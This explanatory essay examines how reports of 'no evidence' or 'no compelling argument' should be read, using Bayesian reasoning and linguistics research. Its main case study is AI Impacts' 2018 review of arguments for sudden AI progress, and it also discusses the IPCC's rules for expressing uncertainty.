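# Reporting Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence in AI Risk Research

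## What a report of finding nothing can mean

Researchers who look for a danger from artificial intelligence (AI) and do not find one may write "we know of no compelling argument that X", where X is the danger. People who test AI models write similar sentences ("we observed no harmful behaviour"), as do people who review the literature ("there is no evidence that X"). Such sentences are usually true, but they are true in very different situations, and a reader often cannot tell from the words which one applies.

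The version about arguments could be true in any of five situations. Perhaps nobody has ever looked for an argument that X. Somebody may have spent an afternoon on the question, or a good team may have spent three years on it and talked to everyone who worries about X. The researchers may be undecided, having found several half-convincing arguments but none they would call compelling. Or they may think X is false and have chosen a mild way to say so. A government deciding whether to prepare for X would want to respond quite differently in each case.

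*Absence of evidence* means that nobody has found anything, whether or not anyone looked in a way that would have found it. *Evidence of absence* means that someone searched in a way that would probably have found the thing if it existed, but found nothing. All five situations involve absence of evidence, or at least of compelling evidence, but only a thorough search that found nothing is sure to provide evidence of absence. Authors who are undecided, or who think X is false, may base that judgment on a search or only on a general distrust of alarming claims.

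### How much a failed search tells

A small piece of probability theory connects the two terms. A blog post with the title *Absence of Evidence is Evidence of Absence* (2005) derives it from three numbers: the probability *p* that X is true before anyone looks, the probability *q* that a search turns up evidence for X if X is true, and the probability *q′* that it turns up such evidence although X is false (a false alarm). People who come back with nothing are in one of two positions. Either X is true and they missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*), or X is false and nothing misled them, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q′*). The probability of X after finding nothing is the first as a share of the two together:

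P(X | nothing found) = *p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q′*)]

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new information, applied to a search that found nothing. For anyone who was unsure about X beforehand, finding nothing lowers the probability of X below *p* exactly when *q* is greater than *q′*, meaning that the search was more likely to find something if X were true than if it were false.

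Suppose *p* is 20% and false alarms never happen. Then 200 of every 1,000 claims like X are true. Searchers who detect a true claim 90% of the time will miss 20 of those 200. They will also find nothing for the 800 false claims, so when they find nothing, the chance that the claim is true is 20 in 820, or 2.4%. Searchers who detect a true claim only 10% of the time will miss 180, which makes the chance 180 in 980, or 18.4%.

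| Search | True claims missed | False claims | Probability of X after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Detects X 10% of the time | 180 | 800 | 18.4% |
| Detects X 90% of the time | 20 | 800 | 2.4% |

Researchers in any of the three rows could honestly write "we have found no evidence that X". The weak search is barely more informative than no search. Even the strong search leaves some chance that X is true. To lower that chance from 20% to below 1%, a search would need to detect X about 96% of the time when it is true.

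The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of a finding separately from anyone's starting opinion. It is the probability of a result if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For finding nothing, the ratio is (1 − *q*)/(1 − *q′*), which is 0.1 for the strong search, 0.9 for the weak one, and 1, meaning no evidence either way, when nobody looked. Two readers can accept the same ratio and still disagree afterwards. A reader who began at 80% instead of 20% would be at about 29% after the strong search, which is still high enough to worry about for many dangers.

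The rule has conditions, which the philosopher Christopher Stephens (2011) explains in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* with an example about bear tracks. If there are no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin, that is evidence that no bear has visited. But if a friend staying at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, the snow would be clean either way, so clean snow is not evidence about bears. Someone who never looks at the snow also learns nothing from seeing no tracks, because they would see none even if a bear had visited. According to Stephens, one has to search for a sign that is more probable if X is true, and then take into account everything else one knows about how the sign might have gone missing.

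The astronomer Carl Sagan applied the familiar slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to intelligent life on other planets, and the statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland gave it a well-known medical form in 1995. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and reasoning, argued the opposite in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007), saying that in probability theory, absence of evidence is always evidence of absence. He reasons that today's probability of X is a weighted average of its probability if the evidence turns up and its probability if the evidence does not. If the first is higher than today's probability, the second must be lower.

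Yudkowsky gives the example of the California politician Earl Warren, who in February 1942 testified at a congressional hearing about Japanese Americans. When a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage, Warren replied that this lack was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested a coordinated strike to come. Yudkowsky answers that if sabotage would have been evidence for a fifth column (a secret organisation of saboteurs), then the absence of sabotage must be evidence against one, however weak.

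Warren could have made a better case. If he had started with equal odds on a disciplined fifth column waiting for orders, a loose one that would already have struck, and none at all, months of quiet would have ruled out the loose one and raised the probability of the disciplined one from a third to a half. That would have given him some reason to worry more about a coordinated attack. But the probability of no fifth column would also have risen from a third to a half, so the probability of a fifth column of either kind would have fallen from two thirds to a half. Silence can make one particular threat more probable, but it makes the danger as a whole more probable only if danger produces silence more reliably than safety does, and anyone who thinks so needs to argue for it.

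In a 2009 paper on the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober distinguished whether an observation is evidence at all from how strong that evidence is. He used the law of likelihood, under which an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly it does so. This comparison doesn't depend on how probable either hypothesis was beforehand. His main case is the fossil record. A fossil halfway in form between two living species is evidence that they share an ancestor, and under the law of likelihood, failing to find one can be evidence that they do not. But very few animals leave fossils and people dig up only a fraction of those, so finding none is nearly as probable with a common ancestor as without one, and the ratio is close to 1. Sober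 also discusses a fisherman whose net has holes so wide that small fish swim through. He would catch no small fish in any lake, whether or not it contained them.

The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" and its denial are compatible once somebody states how good the search was. Yudkowsky is right that finding nothing makes a thing less likely to exist, provided the search had some chance of success. The slogan is a good warning that this change may be tiny, which his post allows, and it is correct where nobody has looked. *Zvi's Law of No Evidence*, a forum post, reconciles the two in the same way, using the example of Bigfoot, the legendary North American ape. "There is no evidence of Bigfoot" could mean that explorers looked and did not find him, or that nobody looked.

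Statisticians describe the quality of a search by its *statistical power*, the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. Power corresponds to *q*, and it depends on the stated size. A trial with 80% power to detect a doubling of some risk misses a real doubling one time in five, and it may have almost no power to detect a 10% increase.

A *confidence interval* is the range of effect sizes that the data leave reasonably possible at a stated level of confidence, usually 95%, and its top end is an *upper bound* on the effect. Two studies can both report "no significant effect" when one has an interval from −2 to +3 percentage points and the other from −20 to +30, and only the first has excluded a large effect. (A run of safety tests without a single failure comes with an upper bound too.)

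Researchers call a study that did not detect what it looked for a *null result*, whether its data suggest there is no effect or are too weak to tell. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues re-examined the null results in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, a large effort to repeat published cancer experiments, and found that many of them were inconclusive. They used two tools that distinguish "no effect" from "cannot tell". For an equivalence test, researchers choose the largest effect that would be too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. A Bayes factor compares how likely the data are if there is no effect with how likely they are if there is some effect.

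Analysts usually take the starting probability *p* from a *base rate*, which is how often something happens in comparable cases. *Likelihood* is how probable someone judges an event to be, and *confidence* is how good the evidence behind that judgment is. If one analyst puts X at 20% because nobody has studied it and another puts it at 20% after ten years of work, they agree on the likelihood, but the second can have far more confidence in the figure.

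### When the thing sought is an argument

"We know of no compelling argument that X" is evidence that no such argument exists only to the extent that the writers would have come across one by now if it did. That depends on how many capable people have tried to make the case, for how long, and whether any of them wanted it to succeed. It also depends on whether the argument needs data or concepts that nobody has yet, and whether someone who had it would publish it. Even if the writers have seen the argument, they may not recognise it as compelling if they dislike its conclusion. The report may be quite informative if hundreds of specialists have debated the question for decades, but it is close to worthless if somebody first posed the question last year.

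X can also be true without there being any good argument for it within reach, which is less of a problem with bear tracks. Many things have happened that had no compelling argument in their favour beforehand. The chance of detecting X by looking for arguments is therefore the chance that a compelling argument would exist if X were true, multiplied by the chance that the authors would find it if it existed. If these are 50% and 60%, *q* is 30%, and finding nothing lowers a starting probability of 20% only to about 15%. Even if the authors had read and understood every existing argument, the probability would fall only to 11%, because half the time there would be no compelling argument to find even if X were true.

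False alarms matter here too, because clever people can produce persuasive arguments for false claims. If they did so as often for false claims as for true ones, *q* and *q′* would be equal, and the lack of a persuasive argument for X would not be evidence for or against X.

Researchers can often truthfully say both "we know of no compelling argument that X" and "we know of no compelling argument that X is false." Reporting only the first sounds reassuring but leaves out half of what they know.

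### Why readers hear "no"

Ordinary English leads readers towards the strongest of the five meanings. "I don't think it will rain" literally means only that the speaker lacks the belief that it will rain, so someone who had never thought about the weather could say it truthfully. But listeners take it to mean "I think it won't rain". Linguists call this *neg-raising* because the "not" sits in a higher clause than the one people apply it to.

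The linguist Laurence Horn, in *The Cloud of Unknowing*, sets out the classic explanation, which Renate Bartsch gave in 1973, of why "I don't believe it will rain" is heard as "I believe it won't rain." The hearer assumes that the speaker has thought about the matter and believes either that it will rain or that it won't. Since the speaker denies believing that it will, the hearer concludes that the speaker believes it won't. The reasoning is valid, but the initial assumption fails for research, because researchers in particular may have thought hard about a question without reaching a conclusion.

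The inference also disappears when the context removes that assumption. *The lexical and grammatical sources of neg-raising inferences* (An and White, 2019) gives the example of Bill, who has no idea who killed Caesar and isn't even sure that Brutus and Caesar were alive at the same time. A reader who knows this won't take "Bill doesn't believe Brutus killed Caesar" to mean that Bill thinks Brutus didn't kill Caesar.

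The effect depends heavily on the verb. An and White asked 1,108 people about sentences with 925 different English verbs. Participants rated how likely it was that a speaker who said, for example, "I don't think that a particular thing happened" meant "I think that that thing didn't happen". *Think* and *believe* showed strong neg-raising, while *say* and *know* generally did not.

*Know* has an exception, though. "I didn't know that Jo left" takes it for granted that Jo left, but "I don't know that Jo left" can suggest that the speaker thinks Jo stayed. Horn reads the second sentence more cautiously, as one that tends to deny only that the claim is justified. A scientist who says "we don't know that X is dangerous" means nearly the same thing, but a reader could easily conclude that the scientist thinks X is not dangerous. Horn also counts *likely* among the expressions that allow neg-raising,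 so "it is not likely that X", which is literally true of a coin toss, comes across as "X is unlikely".

"We know of no compelling argument that X" is not a neg-raising sentence, because "no" modifies "argument" and there is no verb like *think* or *believe* whose negation could be read as applying to X. But a retelling can add such a verb. A journalist might write "the authors don't think that X", and the next reader might take that to mean "the authors think that X is false", though each step looks like a fair paraphrase.

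Psychologists have found that people are more discriminating about arguments from missing evidence than logic textbooks, which list the *argument from ignorance* as a fallacy. The textbooks' stock example is "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argued in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that such arguments vary in strength and are often merely weak. In their experiment, people read short dialogues and rated how convinced a character should be. Fifty tests of a claim persuaded them more than one test, and a positive finding persuaded them more than a negative one.

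The preference for positive evidence over negative evidence is often correct. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, compare "this drug is toxic because a toxic effect was observed" with "this drug is not toxic because no toxic effects were observed". Suppose a test detects 60% of toxic drugs and correctly clears 95% of harmless ones, and half of the drugs are toxic. A positive result then makes a drug 92% likely to be toxic, while a negative result makes it only 70% likely to be safe. Many clinical and psychological tests are likewise better at avoiding false alarms than at detecting every case.

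In the first of two further experiments in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005), 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read dialogues on four topics, including the privatisation of public transport, and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be. Arguments for a positive conclusion averaged 4.53 and arguments for a negative one 4.27. Arguments from a good source, such as a research body, averaged 5.58, against 3.21 for a poor source, such as passers-by in a television street interview. The average was 4.47 when the listener already leaned towards the conclusion and 4.32 when the listener leaned towards it less. The difference between good and poor sources was thus about nine times the difference between positive and negative conclusions. However, a source concluding that privatisation is *not* beneficial is not quite the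 same as a search that found nothing, so the earlier comparison of one test with fifty is closer to the problem here.

The second experiment, with 72 undergraduates, tested the ghost argument directly. It used the idea of *epistemic closure*, meaning how complete a record is. Railway timetables list every stop, so a train does not stop at a station missing from its timetable. Similarly, if the organiser of a staff picnic reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming", this means Smith is coming if everybody has replied, but is uninformative if nobody has. Hahn and colleagues gave participants arguments based on a timetable, a library catalogue, hospital notes and a newspaper archive. Arguments with the same form as the one about ghosts (nothing in the record denies it, so it is true) averaged 3.36 out of 10, which is low but well above zero. For the library catalogue, this form averaged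 6.16, higher than the 4.0 for the more usual form (the catalogue does not list the book as being there, so it is not).

The participants, mostly students, rated invented conversations, judging how convinced somebody else should be. Still, they did respond to the number of tests, the quality of the source and the completeness of the record, all of which ought to matter. They could do so because the experimenters gave them this information, which readers have to guess when a report says only that there is "no evidence".

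The philosopher Paul Grice observed that hearers expect speakers to follow certain maxims, including the maxim of quantity, "Make your contribution as informative as is required". An *implicature* is what hearers conclude from that expectation, beyond the literal words. When an expert says only "there is no evidence" of a danger, readers assume that the expert looked for it, because an expert who had not looked could easily have said so.

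Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, measured how much people read into an omission. They showed 95 students a fictional university application to study mathematics. About two thirds of the students then read a reference that praised the applicant only for being punctual and trying to look smart. When the reference came from the applicant's mathematics teacher, it lowered the students' ratings of his suitability, which had started at about 58 out of 100. The same words from a tutor who met him once a term made no reliable difference. The remaining students first read the teacher's strong praise for his mathematical ability, and the remark about punctuality then raised their ratings. Nearly all the students who saw only the faint praise judged that the writer was more likely to leave out mathematical ability if the applicant lacked it. This is the likelihood ratio applied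 to an omission, and it is a particular problem for expert authors because readers infer more from what they leave out.

What readers infer from silence depends on what they think the source would like to say. In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) had 325 people read eight dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about the effects of the government's own tax reforms. When the question was whether the reforms had made the country richer, the silence left people thinking that they had not, and when it was whether the reforms had made the national debt worse, the silence left people thinking that they had. Both effects were stronger for the finance minister than for a junior member of parliament, and stronger when the question came in parliament, where lying was illegal, than from a journalist in the street. A model based on Bayes' theorem, with starting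 assumptions from a separate group of 49 people, accounted for 98% of the variation in the average answers, though this somewhat overstates how well the model performs because there were only eight averages to fit.

If people read AI research in the same way, they will feel reassured when a safety group does not mention a danger, because they expect such a group to speak up. They will feel alarmed when a company does not deny a danger in its own product, if they think the company would know about it. In both cases, the group or company may be silent because nobody has tested for the danger.

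## AI Impacts on whether AI progress will jump suddenly

In February 2018, AI Impacts, an organisation that studies how AI is likely to develop, published a review of arguments that AI progress will make a large, sudden jump around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. A big enough jump could give one company or government an overwhelming lead before its rivals had time to react, and safety researchers might have only one important release to prepare for.

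AI Impacts published its review, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), on two websites with different summaries. On its main site, it writes "We aren't convinced by any of the arguments we've seen" for thinking a large jump in AI progress is more likely than the "extremely low base rate for all technologies" suggests. The wiki version of this sentence begins "We do not know of seemingly compelling arguments". In both versions, AI Impacts adds that the topic is controversial and that many thinkers disagree, so it considers this "an open question".

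### Two summaries of one review

The "aren't convinced" summary is probably the older one, though the evidence is indirect. The wiki copy is dated 23 February 2018, with an update on 26 May 2020, and AI Impacts last edited the file in September 2023. On a main-site page about the size of warships, AI Impacts warns that the page may be out of date and sends readers to an updated version on the wiki. If the wiki copy of the review of AI arguments is also the updated version, the "do not know" summary replaced the "aren't convinced" one. Neither copy explains the change.

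"We aren't convinced by any of the arguments we've seen" implies that the authors saw some arguments and judged them. Readers could easily take it as a polite "no", just as they take "I don't think it will rain" as a forecast of dry weather, which linguists call neg-raising. "We do not know of seemingly compelling arguments" would be true even if the authors had never looked for any. It also sounds more neutral, as if it described the state of the debate rather than the authors' opinion.

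Read literally, though, the "do not know" summary is the stronger claim. It means that no argument the authors know even seems compelling, which implies that none convinces them. The reverse doesn't follow, because an argument can seem compelling without convincing anyone, as a slick proof that 1 equals 2 does. The stronger claim also fits badly with the caveat that follows it, because the arguments presumably do seem compelling to the many thinkers who disagree.

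Katja Grace, AI Impacts' lead researcher, described the work more informally in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), the day after it appeared. She did not find any of the arguments in her collection "that compelling yet". But she wrote that many people who had thought about the question gave a substantial probability to "local takeoff", in which one project races ahead of the rest of the world, "so I am probably missing things". She noted that much of the evidence seemed to exist only in personal conversations, and she asked readers to send in arguments she had left out. A reader learns more about the search from this account than from either summary, because it makes clear that this was a first collection and that Grace expected it to be incomplete.

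### What the authors examined

AI Impacts calls a sudden jump a *discontinuity* and measures its size in years of past progress. If a technology had been improving by 10 points a year and one advance put it 50 points above the trend, that would be a five-year discontinuity. AI Impacts gives the example of a 2007 jump in chess program ratings, worth slightly more than five years of earlier progress. It acknowledges that someone has to judge how the old trend would have continued.

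AI Impacts starts with technology in general, where jumps of more than about ten years of progress seem to it to be rare, at least on measures that people naturally care about. It excludes a new product's first step from zero to one, as well as measures that nobody is trying to improve, which would jump if one rich person took an interest. In 2018 it had verified around five jumps of this size, knew of several other likely ones, and had not finished looking. It did not say how many technologies it had searched, which is needed to calculate a rate. Its "extremely low base rate" was therefore itself partly a null result from an unfinished search for jumps.

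They then go through eleven arguments that AI is different. For each, they list counterarguments and, under the heading "Status", give their verdict and often say what would change their minds.

| Argument | Why AI might jump | Verdict in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Hominid variation | Humans achieved far more than other apes after a short stretch of evolution | Shares a verdict with brain scaling |
| Brain scaling | Somewhat larger brains seem to bring much greater abilities, so more hardware might too | Weak, but further research could make it compelling |
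| Intelligence explosion | AI that improves AI would speed up its own progress | The counterargument wins for now |
| One algorithm | Intelligence may depend on a single simple discovery | Weak |
| Deployment scaling | Developers who have built one AGI can cheaply make many copies | Rests on a confusion |
| Train vs. test | Finding and training an AGI takes far more computing power than running one, so developers could run vast numbers at once | Weak, but the authors may have missed a stronger form |
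| Starting high | The first AGI may begin at a high level on some new measure | Unlikely |
| Awesome AlphaZero | AlphaZero, a program that taught itself several board games, may have been a jump | Not investigated |
| Uneven skills | AI that can replace people at a whole job will far exceed them at parts of it | Successfully countered, unless the authors have overlooked similar jumps elsewhere |
| Payoff thresholds | Steady technical gains can produce a leap in value, as when boats first become able to reach the next island | Weak |
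| Human-competition threshold | Being slightly better than humans may be worth far more than being slightly worse | Weak |

The summary sentence covers all of these verdicts, so it applies equally to an argument that AI Impacts considers confused and to one whose factual premise it never checked. The sentence also leaves out some gaps that AI Impacts mentions further down. AI Impacts says it doesn't understand one of the reasons for thinking that AGI might "start high" well enough to explain it. It also promises a section on jumps caused by hardware, which is not among the eleven.

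Some of the counterarguments give reasons to expect gradual progress, as well as finding fault with the arguments for a jump. In reply to the argument about payoff thresholds, AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful once bullets travel at 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would hardly change. AI Impacts thinks nuclear weapons may fit this pattern, since they greatly increased explosive power per kilogram but did not obviously make a similar leap in cost-effectiveness. It adds that it does not know how well the evidence supports the theory.

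### The intelligence explosion and the single algorithm

Human brains do most of the world's thinking, and nobody can improve them much. The argument for an *intelligence explosion* is that AI could work on improving AI, so each advance would make the next one easier and faster. AI Impacts notes that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. But if progress sped up enough in a short time, it would look much like one to people living through it. This process might begin well before AGI, once AI could match humans at a few tasks, such as AI development.

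The counterargument is that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely move fast enough, for long enough, to dominate anything, so someone who expects this loop to be exceptional needs a further reason. AI Impacts reports finding none ("We do not know of such arguments"), but adds that "contenders probably exist" because people discuss the topic so widely. Under "Status", AI Impacts writes that the counterargument currently seems to win, but that the original argument could become strong given a good reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or quantitative models that suggest very fast growth.

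Such models matter because knowing that AI helps to build AI is not enough to predict how fast it will improve. Suppose AI takes one year to double in ability. If each later doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, ten doublings take about six and a half years. If each takes half as long as the last, ten take just under two years. If each takes 10% longer because good ideas get harder to find, ten take about sixteen years. AI could be helping to build AI in all three cases.

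The "one algorithm" argument is that people might discover a simple technology in very few steps, perhaps only one, and that each step would be a huge advance if the technology is also valuable. AI Impacts lists three reasons to suspect that intelligence is simple. Evolution found it fairly quickly. The mental moves needed for the board game Go might cover a large class of other intellectual work. And deep learning, the method behind modern AI, might already be the algorithm and need only more hardware and some adjustment. AI Impacts expects that it has missed other reasons. Discovering the algorithm could cause a jump if nobody has found it yet, but if it is deep learning, the remaining progress would come mostly from adding hardware, which people would traditionally expect to be gradual.

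AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things before, and jumps have still been rare. Anyone who thinks intelligence is simpler than all of those inventions needs a strong reason, and AI Impacts knows of none. It would find the argument compelling if somebody showed both that intelligence is an especially simple innovation and that very simple innovations tend to cause jumps, a pattern AI Impacts had failed to notice.

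This reply relies on the base rate, as do several others. AI Impacts dismisses deployment scaling partly because almost all software is cheap to copy, so if copying caused jumps "we would see them everywhere". It answers the argument about uneven skills by saying that one kind of system often replaces another and large jumps are rare, so replacement can't often cause them. The two halves of the summary are therefore not independent. If jumps are more common than AI Impacts thought, the starting probability would rise and some of its objections would weaken.

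### How far the review supports "unlikely"

In its summary, AI Impacts makes the positive claim that large jumps are rare in technology and reports that it knows of no good argument for treating AI differently. Together these suggest that a large jump in AI is unlikely, and readers can correctly take this to be AI Impacts' view. The caveat also implies that AI Impacts has a view, since it refers to people disagreeing "with us". But AI Impacts has not shown that there will be no jump, and it calls the arguments for expecting one "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

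It is harder to tell how much the words "open question" should change a reader's estimate. Suppose that a large jump has a 5% chance for an ordinary technology, and that there is a 20% chance that AI Impacts has missed or misjudged a sound argument that would raise the figure for AI to 50%. The overall chance is 80% of 5% plus 20% of 50%, which is 14%. That is still unlikely, but it is almost three times the base rate. If the base rate were only 1%, the total would still be about 11%, and nearly all of it would come from the possibility that AI Impacts is wrong about the arguments. A government deciding how much to prepare would want to know how probable AI Impacts thinks that is, but AI Impacts gave no figure.

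### How readers took it

Yudkowsky, an early critic, understood what AI Impacts was claiming and disputed it. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, contains his first comments on the review. It also quotes Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), from a conversation that was not about the review. Yudkowsky thought that Grace's review "raises the level of debate by a lot" but that many of its steps needed more detail. For example, the review responds to the argument from human evolution by saying that evolution was not selecting for the things humans excel at. Yudkowsky did not see why this answered the point that hominids got better at those things so quickly. He also could not tell which of the arguments use past technology to learn how research effort turns into results, and which simply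 treat AI as an ordinary technology unless there is strong proof otherwise. The reply to the "one algorithm" argument looks like the second kind.

Soares objected to the word "discontinuity", which he thought people usually attached to misinterpretations of his view. He mainly expected different teams to build systems in different ways, with some systems improving very steeply from the start, rather than a single system leaping ahead while it was learning. One of those steeply improving systems, he thought, might pass all of human knowledge "in an afternoon" soon after it began working. Grace answered that she usually meant one system doing much better than the previous one, which would include much of what Soares described. Yudkowsky's remarks show that he did not treat the review as a finding that jumps will not happen, but Soares's remarks don't show how he read it.

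Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, links to the review from his FAQ for people in the field, but the link doesn't show how he read it. A comment on LessWrong, where AI Impacts had also posted *Will AI See Sudden Progress?*, is clearer. The commenter, whom the next commenter calls Rohin, wrote that it "Updated me quite strongly towards continuous takeoff (from a position of ignorance)". This is a faithful use of the review, because a person with no view should think a jump less likely after learning that jumps are rare, and the commenter said they started from ignorance.

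One forum user went further in April 2019, describing the review and a companion essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano as "forceful and well-received take-downs" of many arguments for a sudden jump. This mildly overstates the case for the review, since its authors had said that their objections were not decisive. The user had seen no convincing rebuttal in fourteen months, and thought the other side less likely to be right the longer the silence lasted. A MIRI researcher replied that the group still disagreed but had not found time to write a full response. Yudkowsky's longer reply appeared in late 2021, in a written debate with Christiano. The silence had been weak evidence, because people with good objections could easily have been too busy to write them up.

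AI Impacts said it wasn't convinced there would be a jump, and none of these readers reported this as a claim that there won't be one. But they were unusually well informed, and several were AI Impacts' opponents in this debate or knew them. A minister's adviser who read only the summary might have been more likely to make this mistake.

### The later survey of historical jumps

AI Impacts kept looking for jumps in the history of technology, and its later results make "extremely low" harder to defend. In April 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reported on 37 technological trends. Grace and her colleagues found ten events that each clearly added more progress at once than another century of the earlier trend would have, and five more that each clearly added between ten and a hundred years' worth.

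The fuller tally in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends from 21 case studies and includes less clear-cut jumps. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more. The researchers counted 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 of which were a hundred years or more. Some trends jumped repeatedly, such as the speed of passenger travel across the Atlantic, which made at least seven jumps of more than ten years. But the researchers found no such jump in US syphilis deaths, even when penicillin arrived.

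Jumps occurred in 20 of 38 trends, or 53%, which is not an extremely low rate. But the researchers had picked trends that they thought might contain large jumps, so AI Impacts (2015), a project description last revised in 2021, treats the result only as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. Another forum post, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, compares AI Impacts' finding that 32% of trends had a large and clear jump with its author's own count of 12 "big" jumps in 50 technologies. If a stricter investigation confirmed only a third of those 12, as its author supposes, the rate would be 8%. The rate thus depends heavily on which technologies people examine and how strictly they judge jumps.

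The chance of a jump also depends on the length of the period. A trend that lasted a century and jumped once counts as a trend with a jump, but the chance that the jump fell in any particular five-year stretch is only 5%. AI Impacts was asking about a jump near the development of AGI, which could be improbable even if jumps are common in the history of technology.

Yudkowsky's later objection applies to the whole method. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his argument that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know which measure to plot, even if it didn't look gradual at the time. Researchers who choose their measures afterwards could therefore find few jumps in a period that repeatedly surprised the people living through it. AI Impacts counts jumps in measured trends, but a government may care more about how often it will be surprised.

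The wiki copy of the 2018 review does not reflect any of this, although its date indicates that AI Impacts updated it six weeks after Grace announced the ten very large jumps and the five smaller ones. It still refers to "around five examples" and an unfinished investigation, and its summary still describes the base rate as extremely low.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The "Status" entry on the intelligence explosion states what evidence would strengthen the argument, so a reader can work out how a new measurement would affect it. For example, a measurement might show that AI progress had doubled in speed, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

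AI Impacts would not count a doubling in the speed of AI progress as a discontinuity, because after a year AI would be only one year ahead of its old trend. To get ten years ahead within a single year, it would have to improve at eleven times the old speed. The finding also wouldn't show whether the next doubling in ability will take half as long as the last one or 90% as long. In the earlier example, that is the difference between two years and six and a half.

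Still, such a finding would be directly relevant to what AI Impacts said would change its view. It asked for a strong reason to expect a feedback loop that is both unusually fast and persistent. A loop that had already doubled the pace of progress would be good evidence of speed but much weaker evidence of persistence. AI Impacts also mentioned quantitative models, and a single measurement of the pace could inform such a model but not replace it. In 2018, AI Impacts could say that most feedback loops have little effect and that it knew of no reason to think this one would be different. The finding would provide a reason, and it would then be fairer to call the question "undecided" than to say the counterargument wins.

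### A clearer summary

The authors could have put the search, the base rate and their own judgment in the summary, using only what they knew in February 2018:

> We collected eleven arguments that AI progress will make a large jump near AGI. We have not checked the facts behind one of them, we have not covered jumps caused by hardware, and we have probably missed other arguments. Jumps worth more than ten years of progress seem rare in technology generally. We have confirmed about five, but have not finished looking. None of the arguments convinces us that AI is much more likely to jump than other technologies, so we think a large jump is unlikely. Many people who have studied the question disagree, and we could easily change our minds.

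This is about twice as long as the original summary. An update for 2026 would replace the five confirmed jumps with the fifteen that Grace and her colleagues found in 37 trends, and say that they chose those trends because they expected jumps. The authors would still need to add their own probability of a large jump, which nobody can work out from either version of the review.

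## Expert assessments for governments: the IPCC and the International AI Safety Report

AI Impacts left its readers to guess how sure it was. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, has been working since 2000 on a fixed vocabulary meant to tell readers how sure it is. Hundreds of scientists write each of its main reports, which come out every six or seven years. They often have to report on dangers that nobody has managed to measure.

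### Confidence and likelihood

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks authors to first rate the evidence for a finding and the level of agreement separately. They rate evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust", depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and agreement as "low", "medium" or "high". They then combine the two ratings into one of five levels of *confidence*, from "very low" to "very high". There is no formula for this, but more evidence and more agreement generally mean more confidence. Authors also have to explain in the chapter how they reached their rating, so that readers can check it.

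*Likelihood* has its own scale, which ties seven terms to probabilities. Intelligence agencies have similar lists.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC has rules for when authors should use each scale. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report those two ratings without a confidence level or likelihood. If they know the direction of a change but not its size, they should give a confidence level if they can. They should give an event's likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and then they need not state the confidence. When IPCC authors follow these rules, "very unlikely" on its own means that the event has at most a 10% chance and that the evidence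 for this is good. Readers cannot infer the quality of the evidence from "we do not know of seemingly compelling arguments".

Mastrandrea and colleagues also forbid authors from writing "about as likely as not" when they don't know how probable something is, a common way of hiding ignorance. Authors must rate the evidence and agreement instead. Confidence is not a probability, so "low confidence that X" doesn't mean that X has a 20% chance, or any other particular chance.

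### "Low confidence" in a trend

In a 2012 special report on extreme weather, IPCC authors had low confidence about whether floods had been getting worse or better worldwide. River gauges cover too few places for too short a time, and dams and changes in land use also affect floods. The authors warned in their summary that low confidence in an observed change "neither implies nor excludes the possibility of changes". Reading their low confidence as "probably no increase" and "probably no decrease" would imply that floods had stayed about the same, and they had no good evidence for that either.

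Despite this warning, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. made the mistake in March 2014, in an article about the rising cost of natural disasters for the news site FiveThirtyEight. He cited the IPCC as finding little evidence of an increase in floods, droughts, hurricanes and tornadoes. To readers tempted to think that costs were rising because more storms were happening, he replied, "They're not." But the IPCC had reported the year before that it had low confidence in any long-term global change in hurricanes, partly because older records are unreliable.

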